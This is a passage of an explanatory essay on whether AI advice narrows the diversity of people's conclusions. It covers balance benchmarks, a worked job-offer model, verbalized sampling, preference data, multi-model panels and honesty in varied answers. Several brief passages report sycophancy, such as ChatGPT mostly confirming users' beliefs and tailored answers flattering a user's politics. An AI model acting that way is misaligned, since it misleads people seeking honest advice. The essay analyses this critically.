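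Forethought replies that these constraints are loose. Someone who asks how to vote may start with only weak views, both on the question and on how to think it through, and would be happy with many kinds of answer. Few people would switch products because an answer ended with a slightly annoying invitation to reflect on their values. Competition therefore puts almost no pressure on details such as a closing question about regret.

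The counterargument also conflates two opposite effects of competition on diversity. Customisation could make the answers users get more varied, provided that people use it and don't just ask to hear their own opinions. But Forethought notes that competition may also push every company towards a narrow range of characters for its models, and that the few leading companies may copy what works from each other. That would limit any one company's influence over the public but make the advice people get more uniform. The essays that rival companies' models wrote for *Argument Collapse* look more like this second outcome, because they drew on a small shared stock of arguments.

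### How the balance tests work

Most tests of balance start from a list of views that an answer ought to include. Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for scoring an answer against such a list. Let O_H be the set of perspectives that people support and O_M the set that the model's answer contains. Then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

If people support six perspectives and an answer offers five, four of which are among those six, its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/5. A model could raise its coverage by listing as many perspectives as possible, but the unsupported ones would lower its validity.

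The difficult step is deciding what counts as a match. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses a program to score the similarity between each perspective in an answer and each one on the human list. The program accepts a pair only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity passes a threshold, then removes both and repeats. This prevents one vaguely worded sentence from counting as several views. The paper also scores uniqueness by grouping near-duplicates and dividing the number of groups by the number of perspectives. It calculates both coverage and uniqueness within a single response, so a model that gave the same excellent answer every time would always get full marks.

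**OvertonBench**, which that paper calls OP-Bench, uses people's ratings of how well each model's answer represents their own view. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), with 1,209 participants representative of the US population, 60 questions and eight models. They group participants who hold similar views, and count a view as covered if the people who hold it generally feel well represented. A model's OvertonScore is the average share of views covered. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, and DeepSeek V3 did best. An automated version ranks models in nearly the same order as people do, with a correlation of 0.88. Since the participants were all American, the scores don't measure whether an answer covers the views people hold in Norway. Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed the field up to October 2026, found no eligible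 work that tests Overton pluralism separately for countries or subgroups.

**Anthropic's test of even-handedness**, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposite sides, such as asking for an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model reads both answers and judges whether they show the same depth, engagement and quality of evidence. It separately records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The developers have since replaced most of these models, but the leading scores were already close to 100%.

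**OpenAI's evaluation of political bias** varies how the user asks. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
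- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Charged wording still had some effect, which was largest for strongly charged liberal prompts. A model can get a perfect score only if its answers don't vary with the user's politics, so the test treats that source of diversity as a fault, much as the Model Spec does.

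### Two models with the same scores

A small example shows why high scores on such tests can't show that users' conclusions remain diverse. A thousand people have the same job offer, and they all agree on how to rate six considerations, from −1 (entirely for staying) to +1 (entirely for going). Pay gets +0.9, prospects +0.6 and new experiences +0.3. A partner's job gets −0.9, friends −0.6 and housing costs −0.3.

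The repeating model always lists pay, prospects, friends and housing costs. The varying model gives that list half the time, and otherwise lists prospects, new experiences, a partner's job and friends. Each answer has two considerations on each side, so coverage is always 4/6 and validity 4/4. Pay is a stronger reason than housing costs, and the considerations in the repeating model's list average +0.15. The varying model's other list averages −0.15, an equal tilt in the opposite direction. A judge who measured the strength of every reason perfectly, and cared equally about tilts in either direction, would therefore give every answer from both models the same mark.

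Suppose 500 people lean slightly towards going, at +0.04, and 500 slightly towards staying, at −0.04. As in the earlier model of framing, the answer takes a quarter of each reader's attention, so a leaning L becomes 0.75L + 0.25 × (average of the list). The list that includes pay adds 0.0375, which moves someone from −0.04 to +0.0075, so they accept the job. The other list subtracts the same amount, which moves someone from +0.04 to −0.0075, so they stay.

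| | Repeating model | Varying model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of each answer | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Validity of each answer | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Size of each answer's tilt | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Considerations that reach at least some users | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| People who change their minds | 500 | 500 |
| Final split (take : decline) | 1,000 : 0 | 500 : 500 |

With the repeating model, nobody reads about a partner's job, the strongest reason to stay. The example exaggerates the outcome by making everyone nearly undecided and giving them identical values. But the scores in the first three rows would be the same for any values, because they don't depend on how often the model gives each answer. The varying model doesn't give better advice, since each user still misses two considerations at random.

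Better coverage would solve the problem in this example. An answer that listed all six considerations would have an average of zero and change nobody's mind, even if all thousand people read it. A perfect coverage score would therefore protect readers against a push from omitted considerations. But when a model covers only about 40% of views, its readers could all miss many of the same ones. The order of the points, the headings and the closing question can also push readers without affecting coverage.

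### Tests that could tell them apart

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question many times and score the answers as a set. Researchers can count how many considerations appear anywhere in the set, how often two answers list the same considerations, and how often each closing question recurs. Ten answers would almost certainly be enough to tell the two models apart, because the chance that the varying model gives the same list ten times is 1 in 512. But finding a consideration that appears in only 2% of answers, with 95% confidence, requires about 150 samples.

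An overall score for the set can still look good when a view is lost. Wu and Bodhwani give an example where people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences, is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose. They also warn that results depend on whether a test measures the model's raw probabilities for each option, the answers it gives when sampled or the percentages it reports when asked. A test that sends bare questions to a model may also miss the effects of memory and standing instructions in the product that people use.

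**Varied user profiles.** A second kind of test varies who is asking, because real users don't all send the same message. The Dutch data protection authority did this with 1,500 fictitious voters. If researchers also sample several answers for each profile, they can use the law of total variance to separate differences due to context from those due to chance. Wu and Bodhwani describe a related measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, of whether a model flattens or exaggerates the differences between countries.

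But more variation in answers between profiles isn't always better, since an answer that changes because someone votes Democratic may be flattery. Researchers have to decide in advance which details ought to matter. Including some that shouldn't would help catch a model that reacts to labels. Invented profiles can also be stereotypes, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that a plausible persona is no substitute for a real respondent. Even with ideal profiles, the test measures only the model's answers.

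Finding out what people conclude requires an experiment on people. Existing experiments mostly report average shifts and rarely vary whether participants read the same text. A trial could test four kinds of AI advice, either balanced or one-sided and either identical for all participants or varied, and add a fifth group that gets no AI. The fifth group should be free to search the web or ask a friend, as people would without AI. Everyone would record their leaning and what matters to them before reading anything, and their decision afterwards.

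If everyone in the identical condition reads the same text, the result may depend on quirks of that text. The researchers should therefore divide participants into groups of, say, 100. They should draw one answer for each group in the identical condition and a separate answer for each person in the varied condition. Suppose an answer typically raises or lowers the share who take the job by 10 percentage points from an average of 50%. In the varied condition these effects average out, so the groups' shares differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the identical condition everyone in a group is influenced by the same answer, so the standard deviation rises to about 11 points.

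With twenty groups per condition, a standard test for a difference in variance would detect this more than 90% of the time. The trial would need 10,000 people in all, including those without AI. If the typical push were 5 points, the same trial would miss it more often than not. Pooling the groups would hide an effect of any size, because groups pushed towards going would offset groups pushed towards staying. Outside an experiment, the users of a single model are more like one very large group, so nothing would offset the push.

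The trial should also record how good the decisions are, because a narrower spread can mean that people have stopped making mistakes. Researchers could include some questions with answers they can check, such as forecasts, and score both individuals and the group's average. For personal choices, they could compare each decision with the priorities the person stated beforehand and ask a year later how the person feels about it, although people tend to grow fond of whatever they chose.

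Even a trial this large would leave out a lot. Fixed texts make the comparison clean, but real users ask follow-up questions and steer the conversation. Whoever decides which answers count as balanced would probably rely on the same kinds of judgement as the existing tests. The trial also wouldn't capture what happens when people repeat the advice to friends for years, or when developers train the next model on what those people wrote.

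## What changes to a model do to each property

If a trial showed that a model's users were converging for no good reason, the developer would have to decide which parts of an answer should vary before changing the model. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation is good or bad only relative to a purpose. Answers should agree when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, but should usually differ when it is usefulness to one person or fair representation of different groups. One question can involve several purposes. For example, everyone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same verified facts about drug interactions, and no answer should recommend a dangerous dose, but each answer should offer a range of treatments.

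Progress on one aim can also harm another. For example, leaving age and race out of a medical answer avoids stereotypes but can make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra describes such conflicts but doesn't say how to resolve them.

### More viewpoints in every answer

The simplest change is to tell or train the model to cover more views. This improves balance almost by definition, at least until the extra views lack support or the answer becomes too long to read. In the job-offer example, listing all six considerations removed the tilt.

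Fuller answers can differ less from one another. If ten considerations bear on a question and each answer lists four, there are 210 possible selections. If each lists eight, there are 45, and if each lists all ten, there is only one. Dhingra reports that current models already tend to combine several perspectives in one answer rather than vary between answers.

A complete list could keep readers' conclusions diverse or make them more alike. It gives the person with an ailing parent and the person with large debts the reason that matters most to each, so they may still reach very different conclusions. But if most readers absorb only the first four points and the order never changes, they have in effect all read the same short list. On factual questions, a complete list can also create false balance.

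### More randomness

Raising the temperature is easy, but it changes a model's wording more reliably than the views it expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested three temperature settings on 21 models and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the answers.

Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in the paper on raters' taste for familiar text, changes the request instead:

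1. Ask the model for several answers, usually five, and for the probability of each.
2. If the user needs a single reply, pick one at random, either using the stated probabilities or giving each answer an equal chance.
3. If more answers are needed, repeat the request.

The reasoning is that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for several jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set, which should resemble the variety the model saw in pre-training. The table shows how different the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical.

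| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list without probabilities produces 59% to 89% of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking for probabilities adds little or nothing. When asked for up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers without probabilities and 84.3% with them. A small Llama model covered 88.6% without them and 89.8% with them.

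The probabilities do have one use: they let the developer control how varied the answers are. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers with probabilities below a threshold, and variety rose as they lowered it. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, whose writing got somewhat worse.

For advice, the second step matters most, because it determines which property the method can improve. If a chat service shows all five answers, each user sees more views, but everyone may see much the same five. If it draws one answer for each user, answers vary across the population, but each is no more balanced than it would otherwise have been. Drawing one of five also requires generating about five times as much text. A threshold low enough to produce a fresh joke could also produce strange medical advice. The experiments covered creative writing, simulated conversations and questions with several right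 answers, but did not measure what readers conclude.

### Training on more varied preferences

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies for raters to compare, developers can't learn from the ratings that people differ in this way.

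A survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India measured how much people differ. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests, written to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country, while English answers from 21 models covered only 41% of their preferences. The models nearly always favoured secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over economic and physical security.

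Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They do this by asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". On average, 15% of sets of four separately drawn answers included a traditional one, and asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. The share of sets with an answer that put security first rose from 30% to 53%.

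They then fine-tuned models to favour one chosen value. Models tuned on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the varied sets won about 70–90% of the time. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the win rates show what a model can learn from the data more than how people would rate its answers.

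The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree. Such data are expensive because raters earn $28–90 an hour.

The data alone won't make a model's answers more varied. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular reply to the grieving user and 40% prefer the religious one. If each rater gives 1 to the reply they prefer and 0 to the other, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4. With β at 0.05, reward training on these averages would take a model that gives the two replies equally often and make it give the secular one about 98% of the time. The individual ratings show the disagreement, but it is lost when they are averaged. To keep both replies in use, the developer has to reward the model for matching the proportion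 of raters who prefer each reply, or for giving each user the reply that suits them.

### Tailoring answers to the user

Tailoring does the most to make answers differ, but its value depends on what the model tailors them to. In the earlier example of personal choices, people's best answers had a standard deviation of 10, and so did their errors in judging what was best for them. With a weight of advice of 0.5, four kinds of advice lead to quite different results:

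| Advice | Variance of conclusions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 |
| The same for everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Repeats each person's opinion | 200 | 100 |
| Fits each person's circumstances perfectly | 125 | 25 |

If everyone chose what was best for them, the variance would be 100. Advice that repeats people's opinions preserves all their diversity, along with all their mistakes. Fitting the advice to their circumstances instead removes much of the error and keeps the differences that ought to exist. Unfortunately, users often reveal their opinions and their circumstances in the same message. For example, "My mother is ill and I'm dreading the move" contains a fact about the user's life and a hint about which answer the user wants.

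When a model confirms what users believe, as ChatGPT mostly did in the charity experiment, each answer also becomes less balanced. Dhingra adds that tailoring can reinforce stereotypes when a model guesses what someone wants based on the group they seem to belong to.

A model could instead tailor its reasons to each person without changing its recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people would want this. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite choice, and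 was chosen most often, with 40% of selections. People will apparently consult an adviser that disagrees with them if it argues from their own values. This preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, and the study recorded which adviser they would consult but not what they decided.

The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that the same technique could make people's conclusions much more alike if the model gave everyone the same recommendation.

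### Consulting several models

Asking several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. At Spiro's error correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 1.5.

Other tests also find large overlaps in models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that limit the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families, so mixing families would not have noticeably reduced the overlap.

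*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them. This may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

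People who get several answers also have to decide how to use them. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested 348 participants on three kinds of prediction: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. Each adviser was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o worded its explanation.

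Three advisers did better than one on the income task, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and on the dating task, where the median rose from 64% to 68%. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Participants followed unanimous advisers much more often than divided ones. On the income task, they adopted the panel's answer in 84% of cases when all three advisers disagreed with them, and in 44% when only two did. When their first answer was correct, they kept it 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a divided one. A single dissenter therefore helped people keep correct answers, but a three-to-two split among five advisers left them no more accurate than before they read any advice.

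Divided panels are not a sign that something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, extend the jury theorem to include what the user sees. Take K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. The chance that at least two advisers support each side is

P = 1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p)

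As K grows, the chance of such a split and the chance that the majority is right both approach 1. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees such a split about 61% of the time.

Whether splits eventually become more common than correct majorities depends on the advisers' accuracy, p. For large panels, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like p^K. The two shrink at the same rate when 2√(pq) = p, which gives 4q = p, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is split more often than its majority is right. At p = 0.7, this happens with 14 or more advisers.

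A narrow majority is still evidence. Each extra vote on one side multiplies the odds that it is right by p/q, so with p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, an 8–6 split gives odds of (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, or about an 85% chance. A typical 14-adviser majority is right 94% of the time, so it is reasonable to trust an 8–6 majority less.

All of this assumes that advisers make errors independently. Sasahara and colleagues point out that when advisers share errors, they can be unanimously wrong more often than the formula predicts. Together with the experiment, this suggests that chat models that learned from the same text may agree too often, and that people may then follow them more closely than they would follow one model. If agreement raised the weight of advice from 0.3 to 0.5, the variance left after everyone received the same advice would fall from 49% of its original level to 25%.

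Several models can still improve balance if they raise different points or play different roles, like the two assistants in the essay experiment by Kumar and colleagues.

### The user's view first, or evidence without a verdict

A chat service could ask people what they think before it answers. This would leave the answer just as balanced but may reduce its influence on them. *Timing Matters* (2025) warns that early help can keep people on the model's line of thinking, and recommends delaying it until they have come up with their own ideas. But *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that working alone first helped people who had enough time, while people in a hurry did better with the model from the start.

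If the service includes the user's reply in the context, the model can repeat the user's opinion back to them. The service could avoid this by having people write down their view and keeping it from the model until after the first answer.

The model could also withhold its recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each plausible option and leaves the judgement to the person. For a skin lesion, such a system would rule out unlikely conditions and set out the evidence on the rest, instead of naming one diagnosis and defending it. The model could instead mostly ask questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that questions from an AI broadened the range of people's ideas, while its suggestions narrowed the range on one task but not on another.

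A model that withholds its verdict can still push many users in the same direction. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. A quarter read a fixed text of AI-written considerations, and the rest talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. Afterwards, participants who had talked to a model gave more priority to personal interests such as achievement, relative to concern for others and for tradition. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, in nearly the same direction for all three models.

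The shift had mostly disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants faced without AI, and Rahman, Sadek and Desai detected no convergence in the advice people wrote. They caution that, with groups of 50, a study can detect a change in the average but miss a change in spread. After that last dilemma, the spread of people's value profiles had fallen by 8–22% in the three chat groups and risen by 12% among the readers, although the difference was not significant for Claude. People in the chat groups became more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, with no detectable convergence in which values they favoured. Because the comparison group also read AI text, the experiment can't show how chatting with AI or reading its text compares with having no AI help.

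### The same question, different advice

The main objection to varying answers is that two people with the same question may get different advice, and one of them may get worse advice. This is a decisive objection to varying the verdict. Suppose 70% of the people who send a particular message asking whether to take a job would be better off taking it. A model that always recommends taking the job is right for 70% of them. A model that recommends it at random 70% of the time is right for only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so twelve fewer people in a hundred get the right advice. Varying the verdict does no harm only when the odds are even, and in that case the honest answer to everyone is that they are even.

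Varying the verdict at random is also dishonest. If a model tells one person that the evidence favours going and another, on identical facts, that it favours staying, at least one of them has received a false account of the evidence. Giving everyone the same chance of the better answer doesn't justify this, because the developer could have given that answer to all of them. A benefit to the group doesn't justify it either. Kitcher's hundred scientists do better as a group if they split between two methods, but a model can encourage the split openly by telling all of them the odds and how many colleagues are pursuing each method.

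Varying the considerations a model raises is easier to defend than varying its verdicts. If the model asks one friend about regret and the other about who depends on them, the two can compare notes and each use both questions, but they couldn't combine opposite verdicts.

The benefit to the population is also easy to estimate. Suppose every version of a balanced answer shares a tilt of a percentage points, and each version also has a quirk of its own with a typical size of b points, independent of the others. If users are spread evenly over k versions, the typical net push on the population is

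√(a² + b²/k)

With a = 3 and b = 8, one version gives a push of about 8.5 points, four versions give 5, and sixteen give 3.6. Adding versions never brings it below 3, because variety doesn't reduce a tilt that every version shares. The best evidence that varied input carries through to people is the story-writing experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*.

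To stay honest, every answer should still include any consideration whose absence would mislead the reader, so someone who mentions a partner should always read about the partner's work. The order, the examples, the minor considerations and the closing question can vary. A developer would also need to check that the versions are equally good, and drop any that are worse. Even this much variety may be unwelcome in medicine, law and finance, since Dhingra notes that safety there means adhering consistently to professional standards, and that some laws require answers to be traceable.

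In the table, entries marked "evidence" rest on a measurement or experiment, and entries marked "argument" rest on reasoning or a simple model.

| Change | Per-response balance | Population-level diversity |
|---|---|---|
| More viewpoints in every answer | Rises, until answers get too long (argument) | Could rise or fall (argument) |
| More random sampling | Unchanged if each user gets one draw (argument) | Answers vary more with verbalized sampling (evidence); conclusions probably do too (argument) |
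| Training on varied preferences | Can bring in neglected values (argument) | Little change if developers average the ratings (argument) |
| Tailoring to the user | Falls when the model affirms the user's plans (evidence) | Survives when advice echoes users (limited evidence); falls if everyone gets one tailored verdict (argument) |
| Consulting several models | Rises if they raise different points (argument) | Small gain at best, because models share errors (evidence); may fall if agreement makes people defer (argument) |
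| User's view first, or no verdict | No recommendation to tilt the answer, but emphasis can (argument) | No convergence detected in written advice, despite a brief shared shift in values (evidence, one experiment) |
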